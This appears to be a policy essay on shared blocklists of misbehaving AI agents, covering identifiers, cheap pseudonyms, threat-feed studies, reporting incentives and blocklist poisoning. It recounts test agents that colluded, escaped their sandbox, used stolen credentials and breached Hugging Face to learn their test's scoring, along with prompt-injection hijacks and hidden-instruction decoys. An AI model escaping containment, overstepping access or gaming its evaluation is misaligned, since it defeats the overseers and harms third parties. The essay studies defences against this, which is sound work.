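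Cloudflare designed the registry mainly to help websites find agents they may want to admit, but a shop could just as easily load a file of agents to refuse. The format has no required field for the reason for a listing, the evidence or the date of the offence, so a subscriber would have to find these elsewhere or trust whoever wrote the file. An email blocklist can at least return a code for the reason.

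The format does have one advantage for blocking, which is that each line gives the web address where an operator publishes its keys. In Cloudflare's sample card, a key is valid for 30 days, so an entry for the key would soon lapse, but an entry for the address would still apply after the operator changed keys. To escape the block, the operator would have to publish its keys at a new address, which might mean buying a domain name for a few dollars.

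How many innocent parties share a key depends on who signs. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a service that runs web browsers for its customers' agents, first signed with one key for the whole service. A shop that blocked this key because of one bad agent would also have blocked every other customer's agents. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured.

By October 2025, Vercel, Shopify and Visa had also implemented Web Bot Auth, although it was still a proposed protocol and Cloudflare expected details of the card to change. Agent identity was still unsettled in August 2026, when Reid and colleagues listed identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls on agents depend on.

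### Free names make newcomers suspect

If replacing a key or account is free, an operator can leave a bad record behind. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999, published in a journal in 2001) that honest newcomers then suffer too. The paper is about people on auction sites and internet forums, but its argument applies to any system where names are free.

If a shop treats every new agent as well as one with a long, clean record, a fraudster's agent can cheat the shop, take a new name and be treated just as well again. The shop can't tell this agent from a real newcomer. To deter this, it has to treat all newcomers, including the many that have never cheated anyone, worse than agents with good records.

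Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to work out the harm done when people can freely change names. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name at any time. Occasionally a well-meaning player cheats by accident.

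If names are permanent, the players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. This makes cheating unprofitable, and average earnings stay close to the maximum of 1 point per round. With free names, a cheat escapes the punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players sometimes cheat a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway. A player who changes names has to go through this again.

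In a large population where accidents are rare, players following this rule earn an average of about 1 − α/(2 − α) points per round. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), the average is about 0.95, so players lose roughly 5% of what they could have earned because newcomers are distrusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable set of strategies does noticeably better. Waiving the dues after rounds in which nobody cheated, for example, would rarely help, because in a large population somebody cheats by accident in almost every round.

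The travel company whose agent was hijacked meant no harm, but a shop that forgives every operator who blames a hijacking gives dishonest operators an easy excuse. This is a reason to ask for evidence, such as the agent's own records, before removing a flag.

The problem is probably worse for agents than for the players in the game. Each player has only one name at a time, and everyone sees everything they do under it. But an operator can run thousands of agents under different names at once, and victims may never report most of what the agents do.

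### Fees, deposits and permanent names

Charging for names would reduce the need to distrust newcomers, because an operator who abandoned a name would have to pay for another. The right price is hard to set. Suppose a fraudster's agent can collect false refunds of $30 from 20 shops before anyone lists it. A name would have to cost more than $600 to make the fraud unprofitable, but a hobbyist whose agent saves her $50 a year would not pay that much. Friedman and Resnick find the same problem in their game, where a fee can shut out poorer players and still be too low to deter the richest.

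A deposit costs honest operators less than a fee, because they get it back. But someone has to judge when an operator forfeits a deposit, which isn't necessary with a fee. The travel company could lose its deposit over the refund claim unless the judge accepted that a fraudster had hijacked its agent. A new business would also find it harder to tie up the money than an established one.

Another answer is to give each person or company only one name. MIT researchers Ford and Strauss argue that online misconduct usually goes unpunished because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people show up in person and each receive one online name.

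Friedman and Resnick describe an electronic version, which they compare to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A woman types a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with her real signature. An intermediary checks that she has never applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper transfers the intermediary's signature to the letter, so she now has a certified name that the intermediary doesn't know. If she behaves badly under that name, she can't get another.

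For agents, such a name would belong to the operator and would have to cover every agent the operator runs. A flag on one agent would therefore affect the rest, as with any entry that names a legal operator. A limit of one name per operator is easier to enforce for people than for companies, since one person can register several companies.

Friedman and Resnick point out that someone also has to decide how widely each name applies. If the travel company used one name at every online shop, each shop could see a bad record from the others, but the shops could also combine their records of what its agents bought. Using a different name at each shop would keep its purchases private, but no shop would learn about its bad record at another.

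Binding agents to real identities reduces privacy even further. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that a loss of anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, even if only authorised parties can look up a name. Thieves could steal the records that link IDs to people, and governments could demand them. Attackers could also use logs of agents' activity to choose a valuable target and learn which websites it visits, which would show them where to plant hidden instructions.

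If services required IDs, people who run agents on their own computers might have to move to a large hosting company or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest an ID service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. That would help newcomers, but if the IDs were free, the problem of cheap names would return, because operators could replace their IDs at no charge.

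The same paper recommends requiring IDs mainly where an agent can do serious damage, such as in large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs use services under tighter limits. A shop could let an agent without an ID buy luggage tags but require one before paying a refund. This seems a sensible compromise because it adds a check to the riskiest transactions while still letting newcomers do business.

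### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the seven identifiers might work in a real emergency. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

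According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They used flaws in the company's systems and login credentials that its users had left exposed online, and they copied some private data and code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents on 20 July.

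By 9 July, the agents were already using someone else's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, the same day. If the storage service or the Modal customer had noticed the intrusion and shared a flag, Hugging Face might have had two days' warning. The value of that warning would have depended on what the flag named.

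An entry that named a network address would have covered only part of the traffic. The agents sent some of it through the Modal customer's application, and Hugging Face saw actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", which are isolated virtual computers. Blocking the application's address would have cut off the innocent Modal customer and perhaps others who shared the address. The agents had other routes, so the block might not have delayed them for long.

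Accounts would have been more useful to list. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen the agents create any new accounts, so they depended on existing ones. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. Blocking those accounts before the next day could have slowed the attack, although the agents might have found more credentials, as other OpenAI agents had found six exposed ones in May. The block would also have locked out the accounts' real owners. Other users were in the same position. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, reported compromised accounts at four services.

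A blocklist of signing keys would probably have caught nothing, because an agent breaking into a company has no reason to sign its requests. Hugging Face could have refused all unsigned traffic, but that would have shut out ordinary visitors. Blocking the keys that OpenAI's public products use would have turned away those products' users without stopping any of the attackers.

Listing individual agent instances would not have blocked any bystanders, but it would have achieved little. The agents named themselves on the message board, and Hugging Face could not see those names, such as PHASEONE10841. Even with reliable IDs, a list would have needed about 700 entries, and other agents could have continued the work of any that it stopped. If each ID had been linked to the test that launched the agents, an entry for that test would have covered every agent that presented its ID.

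The model version would also have been a poor choice. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that the public could not use. Listing that model would have harmed no outside customers, but Hugging Face didn't know it existed. OpenAI sold the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, commercially. Listing it would have missed most of the attackers and blocked paying customers, whose version still had the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off or reduced for the tests.

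An entry for a tool would have had similar drawbacks. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. Many other companies use Artifactory for ordinary work, and they needed a fixed version more than a ban. Hugging Face's staff thought that the agents' own software was based on a tool for security research, so an entry for that tool could have stopped honest researchers from looking for such flaws.

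OpenAI was the legal operator and the only party that could stop all the agents at once. It was also a Hugging Face customer, so a ban would have interrupted its legitimate work. A warning to OpenAI on 9 July would have been much better than a ban, but it would have required some way to trace the agents to the company. OpenAI itself did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

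A set of indicators finally connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at the storage service. None of these clues identified an agent, and two of them pointed to innocent people's accounts. They were useful because investigators at both companies could compare them. Software that blocked everything on the list would have treated the accounts' owners as attackers.

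## Does pooling reports catch more, and will organisations contribute?

An organisation that pools its reports with others usually learns of more attackers than it would alone, but shared lists still miss most attackers. In one test, nine lists of computers that scan the internet for weaknesses together contained fewer than 2% of the scanners. Contributions are also hard to get, because an organisation that files a report takes on a burden for the benefit of others.

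Pooling reports can help organisations work out why an agent misbehaved, as well as warn others. A shop that receives one false refund claim from an agent can't tell what caused it. If ten shops compare reports, they may find that agents from ten different companies all claimed refunds payable to the same account. The agents are unlikely to have invented the same fraud independently, so someone has probably planted an instruction.

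### Six ways to measure a feed

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 paper by Li, Dunn and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied email bounces), is one of the most detailed studies of how well threat-intelligence feeds work. The researchers collected 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were free, some were paid, and others came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies shared data.

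Li and colleagues sorted the address feeds into six categories, such as scanning, guessing passwords and sending spam. They then defined six measures. In the formulas, |A| is the number of entries in feed A, and A ∖ B means the entries in A that are not in B.

- Volume is the total number of entries in a feed over the period.
- Differential contribution is the share of A's entries that B lacks, or |A ∖ B| / |A|. If A has 100 entries and ten of them are also in B, the result is 0.9. A subscriber who already has B can use this to decide whether to add A.
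- Exclusive contribution is the share of A's entries that appear in no other feed. The formula is the same, with all the other feeds combined in place of B.
- Latency is the delay between an entry's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in this one.
- Accuracy is the share of a feed's entries that belong there. Nobody has a complete record of who is guilty, so the researchers assembled a set A⁻ of addresses that clearly did not belong, such as those of popular websites. Accuracy is then at most |A ∖ A⁻| / |A|.
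- Coverage is the share of what should be in the feed that is actually there. If A⁺ is a set of addresses that should all be listed, coverage is at most |A| / |A⁺|.

A feed can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a list with a single correct entry has perfect accuracy but almost no coverage.

### What the feeds caught and missed

The feeds overlapped little. Among addresses listed for scanning, 73% appeared in only one feed, compared with 88% for password guessing and over 97% in each of the other four categories. The largest hash feed had 944,257 entries and shared almost none of them with the other seven. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2016 data for most of the same address feeds.

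The researchers measured coverage with a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that contacts many of them in a few minutes is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, and the telescope had recorded 363,799 of those as scanners.

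The telescope confirmed about 85% of what the feeds listed, but the feeds missed more than 98% of the scanners. They caught a larger share of the busiest ones, but still only about 10% of those that contacted over 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Scanning is one of the easiest kinds of attack to notice. An agent that files one plausible refund claim at each shop would be much harder to spot.

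Most of the scanning feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first detected it, which would have been too late to help the second shop.

The feeds also contained clear mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. A subscriber with automatic blocking would have cut off access to those sites. Bigger feeds were not reliably more accurate or faster than small ones, so a subscriber can't choose a good feed by size.

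### Two readings of low overlap

Low overlap between feeds could mean that every feed adds something because each watches a different part of the internet, in which case a subscriber should get as many as possible. It could also mean that every feed misses most of what is there, so even a subscriber with all of them would have poor protection.

Low overlap between two feeds can mean that neither has seen most of the attackers. Suppose each feed picks 1,000 addresses at random from the same pool of attackers. If the pool contains 2,000 addresses, about half of each feed's entries should also be in the other, but if it contains 100,000, only about 1% should be.

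But real feeds aren't random samples. If one covers banks and another covers universities, each could list every attacker in its own field and still have no entries in common with the other. Overlap alone can't show which explanation is right.

In *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis*, Metcalf and Spring compared 86 blocklists from January 2012 to June 2014. They found that 96% to 97% of domain names and 82% to 95% of network addresses were on only one list. They concluded that each list describes a distinct kind of malicious activity, and advised defenders to obtain and evaluate as many lists as practical. They also thought that attackers can replace domains so cheaply that no amount of blocklisting will catch everything.

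The two researchers also checked whether overlap was low because the lists identified the same attackers in different ways. One list might include a website's domain name and another the address of its server. They linked domain names to addresses and compared the lists again, but overlap remained low. This mismatch could be a bigger problem with agents. One shop might report the travel company's signing key and another its customer account, and neither would know they had dealt with the same agent.

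*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) made a more direct comparison, using feeds from two leading commercial vendors in a part of the market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, so their feeds should have overlapped much more than lists of unrelated attacks would. Yet on average, only 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of network addresses and 4.0% of domain names for these groups appeared in both feeds.

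When both vendors found the same indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first, though Bouwman and colleagues based this delay on only 44 shared indicators. Some of the low overlap may have come from disagreements about which group was behind which attacks. Even so, an overlap this small is hard to explain unless at least one vendor was missing most of what these groups did.

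The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, but pooling still has some use. Adding a feed puts more attackers on a subscriber's list, though it leaves many more unlisted.

Newer evidence supports this. APNIC's *DNS blocking in practice* (2026) describes a study of protective DNS, a service that refuses to look up domain names on a blocklist. The researchers compared three lists of dangerous domains, each with about 180,000 to 500,000 entries, and found only 665 domains on all three. They then checked the lists against a week of traffic from June 2025 on a network that serves schools and universities.

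Users of the network had looked up 3,140 of the listed domains, and only 30 of those were on more than one list. One list with 180,521 entries matched only 27 domains, so a school that relied on it would have flagged far more domains by adding the other two. But the study did not establish how many of the 3,140 domains were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones all three lists had missed.

### Where sharing helps most

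Counting entries can understate the value of sharing, because some attackers do far more damage than others. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues) studied 45 million addresses that had abused six Google services, including Gmail and YouTube, during two weeks in April 2015. Only 6% of the addresses attacked more than one service within a day, but they accounted for 5% to 43% of the abuse, depending on the service.

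Thomas and colleagues estimated that an average service could catch 14% of its abuse using reports from another. The best result was for fake accounts, 43% of which came from addresses that had also failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software. When the researchers counted only addresses that had failed at least 90% of their puzzles, the figure dropped to 10%. Blocking every reported address would have caught more abuse but turned away many legitimate users.

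All six services belonged to Google, so sharing reports carried no risk of helping a competitor or revealing a failure to one. Separate companies would probably share less. But two online shops have more in common than an email service and a video site, so one shop's report of refund fraud might be more useful to the other.

Sharing also seems to help when a threat is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat) studied a volunteer community that shared malicious domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so the volunteers found most of those first. Similarly, a new trick against AI agents might spread before any established list operator is looking for it.

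Organisations in the same line of business may be especially good at warning each other. A security manager at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that others in his sector often warned his company about threats before its paid suppliers did. That is one person's experience, but it makes sense, because an attacker who has found a way to cheat one company will often try similar companies next.

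### Why organisations don't report

Suppose the first shop's staff spend two hours, at a cost of $60, collecting evidence of the refund fraud and writing it up. Their report saves 20 other shops $30 each, or $600 in total, but is worth nothing to the first shop, which has already deleted the review. Every shop would be better off if they all reported, but each saves money by reading the others' reports and filing none, which economists call free riding.

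Some free riding is harmless. An organisation that reads a list without adding to it takes nothing away from other readers, and many have little to add. Li, Akiwate and colleagues point out in *Clairvoyance* that few organisations are in a position to produce a blocklist themselves. Free riding does harm when organisations that see attacks don't report them.

Commercial vendors avoid free riding by charging subscribers for their data, and the fees pay for collecting it. But most online shops couldn't afford a subscription at $100,000 a year.

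#### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to get around the problem in 2016 by setting up a public exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). CISA runs the voluntary programme, through which companies and agencies exchange indicators that software can read.

Many organisations can join an exchange without any of them contributing much. Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), CISA's exchange for cyber threat information, grew at first. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of federal participants rose by more than 15% in 2019 and 2020, and the number of non-federal participants by 13% (DHS OIG, 2022). But CISA had made little progress in improving the quality of the information. An earlier report had already recommended getting participants to share more (DHS OIG, 2020).

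The number of indicators shared through CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The inspector general blamed a lack of outreach, while CISA attributed part of the drop to a single federal partner that had stopped sharing. An exchange for AI agents could be just as fragile if one large developer supplied most of its reports.

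Funding did not prevent the decline. The Record reported that CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but could not break the spending down further. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency still had no final plan for AIS's future by September 2025.

Government agencies also held back information. The legal news site Mondaq reported that some feared jeopardising current operations, while others preferred to share only within government. A company investigating its own agent might similarly delay reporting, because publishing the details could tip off whoever had hijacked it.

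#### Making members contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, deals with free riding by requiring its members to contribute. One member, the security company Trinity Cyber, supplies several thousand indicators a week, according to Brown (2026) in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*. In return, it receives other members' indicators and some of their research before publication.

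This works well for companies that collect information about attacks as part of their business. A small shop, though, might see only one misbehaving agent a year. If an exchange set a weekly quota, the shop would have to leave or send in weak reports, which could get innocent agents blocked. An exchange could instead require members to report whatever they see, but it could rarely tell when a member had failed to report something.

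### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Even an organisation that wants to help others may be afraid to report. If the first shop wrongly accuses the travel company's agent of fraud, the travel company might sue over its lost business. If competing shops agree to turn away the same customer, they might face a complaint that they are running an illegal boycott. An operator that reports its own agent to a scheme without a safe harbour, such as SAFE, gives injured parties evidence to use against it.

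In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the government or each other. The law firm blog Inside Privacy adds that the Act exempts the shared information from public-records requests and lets companies share it without giving up legal privilege. Companies must follow the Act's requirements to get this protection.

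As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress revived it that November. Short extensions have kept it in force since. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to limit the government's contact with social media companies.

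The uncertainty seems to have had only a modest effect on organisations that already share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would be a serious problem for an exchange of reports on AI agents, since nearly all its members would be new.

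It is also unclear how much of the information such an exchange needs would count as a cyber threat. The hidden instruction in the review probably would, because an attacker used it to take over someone's software. If the travel company's agent had invented the refund fraud on its own, there would be no attacker, and the shop's lawyers might be less sure that it counted. Daniel said the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but Congress should update them. His example was distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers.

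A travel company that admits its agent filed false claims may be embarrassed and lose customers, even if the law prevents anyone from suing it. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, but outsiders then can't check whether the company's account is complete.

### Who sees the most of what agents do

Each shop sees only what agents do on its own site, and each operator sees only its own agents. AI developers that run models for thousands of customers have a wider view, as do the cloud companies that host agents or filter websites' traffic. If its privacy rules allowed it to check its records, a developer might find the same hidden instruction reaching hundreds of customers' agents on the same day. It could then recognise the fraud long before any of the shops did.

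But these companies also have the most to lose from reporting. A developer that announces how easily hidden text can hijack its model gives buyers a reason to choose a competitor's. A cloud company that reports a misbehaving agent may be reporting a paying customer. Both could find it easier to report problems with rivals' products than with their own, so if an exchange relied on them alone, its reports might be misleading about whose agents misbehave.

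Reports from victims such as Hugging Face would help correct this, because victims have no reason to protect the company responsible. But victims usually lack the agent's own records, so an exchange needs the company's reports too.

Developers may be more willing to share an attacker's hidden instruction than the names of the agents that followed it, since a report can include the instruction without revealing whose agent was involved. Reports about rogue agents are harder to get, because there is no outside attacker to blame and the company has to describe a failure of its own product.

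An exchange could copy the Cyber Threat Alliance and give developers access to others' reports only if they submit their own. That would put the most pressure on small developers, which see few incidents themselves and so need the shared reports. The largest developers would lose the least by staying out, because they already see many incidents through their own customers.

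## Can someone get an innocent agent blocked?

Someone probably can get an innocent agent blocked. Researchers got harmless mail servers onto the lists of 14 email blocklist operators, and antivirus companies have marked clean files as malicious after a competitor falsely flagged them. Nobody appears to have shown the same for a shared list of AI agents, and very few such lists exist to test. But attackers have an extra route with agents, because hidden text can steer an agent's behavior.

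Poisoning means deliberately causing a blocklist to name a party that has done nothing wrong. An attacker can file a false report, or trick the victim into doing something that looks like misbehavior so that honest observers report it. A rival of the travel company might try either method before the holiday season to keep the company's agent out of the shops.

### Email traps that treat contact as guilt

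Email blocklist operators catch many spammers with spamtraps, addresses that no person uses. Nobody has a reason to write to such an address, so the operator assumes that any sender who does is mailing in bulk to addresses collected without permission, and lists the server that sent the message. The HADES study by Li and colleagues examined a flaw in this reasoning. An attacker who has found a trap can induce an innocent server to send mail to it, and the operator treats that message as proof that the server sends spam.

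The team's bounce messages named 29 list operators, but over 90% of the domains that used a blocklist used Spamhaus. One false entry there can therefore stop a sender's mail at many organisations that have no independent check on it.

To test the lists, the researchers set up their own mail servers and sent harmless messages that explained the experiment. Fourteen of the 29 operators listed the servers. The quickest took three minutes and the slowest 24 hours. Spamhaus listed a server after three emails. Most of the operators kept the entries for seven to 30 days, although Spamcop listed and delisted a server repeatedly over three days. An attacker could therefore get a victim's mail refused for a week with a few minutes' work. Repeating the attack could prolong the block, because some operators keep repeat offenders listed for longer.

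Three operators, including Spamhaus, also listed domain names that the researchers had only forged as the sender of a message, so this version of the attack requires no action by the victim.

For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues attacked only their own servers. To see whether larger targets were safe, they monitored 50,987 servers that send mail for popular email providers and websites. Over two months, about 77% of these appeared on at least one blocklist and 17% appeared on Spamhaus', so the list operators had evidently not exempted them. About half of the popular domains sent their mail from fewer than 20 servers, which an attacker could plausibly get listed one by one. A big provider might notice and respond to a listing faster than the researchers did with their test servers, but the study could not measure this.

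Traps also catch people who mistype an address, because some trap addresses closely resemble those of popular email services. On 6 February 2023, customers of the Chinese provider that supplied the data sent 1,690 emails to Spamhaus' traps. That day, other servers refused 476,108 of the provider's emails because Spamhaus had listed its servers, compared with a daily average of 18,847. The researchers attribute the jump to the emails sent to the traps. An AI agent could also end up in a trap innocently, by guessing a web address wrongly.

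Four registries, which together run 51 domain endings, delete domains that appear on blocklists, taking down the owner's website as well as the email. Li and colleagues followed 219,961 newly registered domains for a month and saw 7,019 of them listed. Under 11 endings, including .xyz and .online, the registries deleted more than half of the listed domains, some within about a day and others after about five. The researchers did not try to get an innocent domain deleted, but a registry that relies on the listing alone couldn't tell an innocent domain from a malicious one. For agents, the equivalent would be a cloud company closing an operator's account because the operator's agent is on somebody else's list.

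The researchers reported the flaw to all 14 operators, and five acknowledged it. Spfbl promised a fix. Spamcop and Mailspike confirmed the attack but said the cost would make it difficult to defend against. Gbudb and Surbl recognised the potential harm but said it did not affect them significantly. The other nine, including Spamhaus, had not answered when the study went to press. Li and colleagues suspect that some operators have little motive to act because they see themselves as suppliers of information and consider refusing mail the email provider's decision.

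### Decoys for AI agents

Security teams use a broader kind of trap called a honeypot, a fake server, database or password that exists only to attract attackers. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose honeypots designed for hostile AI agents. They argue that a decoy has no legitimate users, so any interaction with it is suspicious and its alerts should have "near-zero false positives". An alert might automatically block a network address or restrict an agent's permissions.

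One such decoy already runs on the open internet. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a fake server that displays text with hidden instructions, which a language model may obey but a person or a simple bot almost certainly won't. The decoy also measures how fast the visitor responds. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, by early 2026 it had recorded over 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, three of which passed both tests. A harmless agent that someone had sent there could also pass, because the tests check whether a visitor is an AI agent, not whether it is hostile.

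The fraudster's review made the travel company's agent file a refund claim. Another text could presumably make it open a decoy or try a fake password. The agent would sign these requests with its real key, so reliable identification would only make the accusation more convincing.

The case for this danger to agents rests on analogy. The HADES experiment showed that contact with a trap can get an innocent mail server blocklisted, and EchoLeak showed that a stranger's text can redirect an AI assistant. Nobody seems to have combined these by steering an innocent agent into a decoy and getting it put on a shared blocklist. In the closest precedent, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention in a footnote, attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those domains. Their discussion of honeypots' limitations covers hostile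 agents that recognise a decoy or feed it misleading signs, but not innocent agents that somebody else has steered there.

Agents could be easier to trap than mail servers. Spamtrap owners keep their addresses secret, but a decoy for agents on the open internet has to be easy to find, perhaps through a search engine, so harmless agents may come across it. But a well-trained agent may refuse a suspicious instruction, whereas a mail server delivers whatever its users send. A decoy can also record what an agent does after the first contact, which helps distinguish an agent that opens one page and leaves from one that spends an hour trying passwords.

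Decoys are also less risky inside a single company. If the travel company put a fake password file where its own agent had no reason to look, and the agent opened it, the company would want to know even if a hijacker was to blame. It could then check the agent's records and clear its memory. But it would be unfair to send the alert to 500 shops as proof that the agent was hostile.

### Forged traffic in the victim's name

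In autumn 2024, an attacker used the same weakness against innocent servers. Tor hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through servers called relays, many of them run by volunteers. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that from 20 October the attacker sent forged packets that made relays appear to be scanning other computers for vulnerabilities. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024), an early account, explains that the attacker aimed the packets at honeypots and at networks that send abuse complaints, sometimes automatically.

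The complaints went to the companies that hosted the relays. A message in the tor-relays mailing list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* says that one host, Hetzner, forwarded a complaint based on just nine forged connection attempts. The complaints, whether from people or automated systems, were made in good faith, and the logs behind them did contain the relays' addresses.

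The attack did limited damage. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reported that Tor's supporters and the security company GreyNoise had traced the forged packets and shut down their source on 7 November, and that the attack had not affected Tor's users. A few relays went offline temporarily, and the Tor Project's *Arti, Rdsys, Tor network health* (2024) acknowledged that answering the complaints was stressful for volunteers.

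This trick would be hard to use against a shopping agent. An attacker can forge the source of a connection attempt because the attempt doesn't need a reply, whereas filing a refund claim takes a two-way exchange. Copying an agent's name is much easier. A shop that reported agents by the names they gave, without checking a signature, could accuse the travel company of something an impostor had done.

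### Verdicts that spread by copying

A false report is more dangerous if its recipients repeat it as their own finding. Antivirus companies share suspicious files through VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus products and shows which ones flag it. Around the start of 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether its competitors were copying one another's verdicts.

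Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, set its own product to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the ten files, according to Kaspersky's account on Securelist, *On the way to better testing*. An earlier test by a German computer magazine had used one clean file, which more than 20 products flagged some months later.

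Copying was probably not the only cause. Kaspersky conceded that some products may have flagged the files because they readily flag anything unfamiliar. Its account omits the results for the ten files it had not flagged, which would have helped separate the two explanations. ESET, a competitor, objected in WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files.

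Kaspersky's own product made a similar mistake that March. Panda Security's *automated false positives* describes a test file that at first only Panda's and Symantec's products flagged. About ten days later, Kaspersky's product identified the file as Bredolab, a known but unrelated piece of malware.

Dr.Web, another Russian company, ran a different test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and a week later half did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself, so by Sharov's account the error spread without anyone planting it.

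Product tests encouraged antivirus companies to copy each other's detections. Kaspersky explained that testers could not check hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they treated many files as malicious because other products did. A company could then lose points for correctly leaving a clean file alone. Companies that sell protection against bad agents could face the same pressure if customers compared them by how many listed agents they block.

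In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation. Two anonymous former employees said Kaspersky had tricked rivals into flagging good files for more than ten years, most intensively from 2009 to 2013. They said its engineers altered important software to look infected and submitted it anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rival products would also flag the genuine version. Kaspersky strongly denied this and said it had been a victim of such an attack in November 2012.

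Someone was certainly altering harmless files to make them look malicious. Microsoft's head of antimalware research told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's product had quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a doctored copy. His team later found thousands of files altered this way. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and nobody publicly identified a culprit.

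Copying can also spread false accusations against websites. In *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues studied software that scores domain names for signs of malicious use. They mainly tested how attackers could evade it, but warn that an attacker could make a harmless domain appear linked to malware. Security companies often collect data from the same sources, so one deception might mislead several of them. Little-visited sites with short registrations are the most vulnerable. A new operator's agent would also lack a long record of good behaviour to set against a false report.

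### How many reports are enough?

An obvious safeguard is to list an agent only after several organisations have reported it. This works well against honest mistakes if the organisations make them independently. If n reporters each have a probability p of wrongly reporting an innocent agent, and the list requires k reports, the probability that the agent gets listed is

P = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

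Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reporters out of n. The sum is the chance that fewer than k of the n reporters make a mistake.

If 20 reporters each independently err 1% of the time and one report is enough for a listing, an innocent agent has an 18% chance of being listed, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. Requiring three reports cuts the chance to 0.1%. But if all 20 copy the same source, they are all right or all wrong, so the chance is 1% whatever the threshold.

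Real reporters probably fall somewhere in between. The table also includes a case with five independent groups of four reporters, in which the members of each group copy one another.

| Reports required | 20 independent reporters | Five groups of four | All 20 copy one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Three | 0.1% | 4.9% | 1% |
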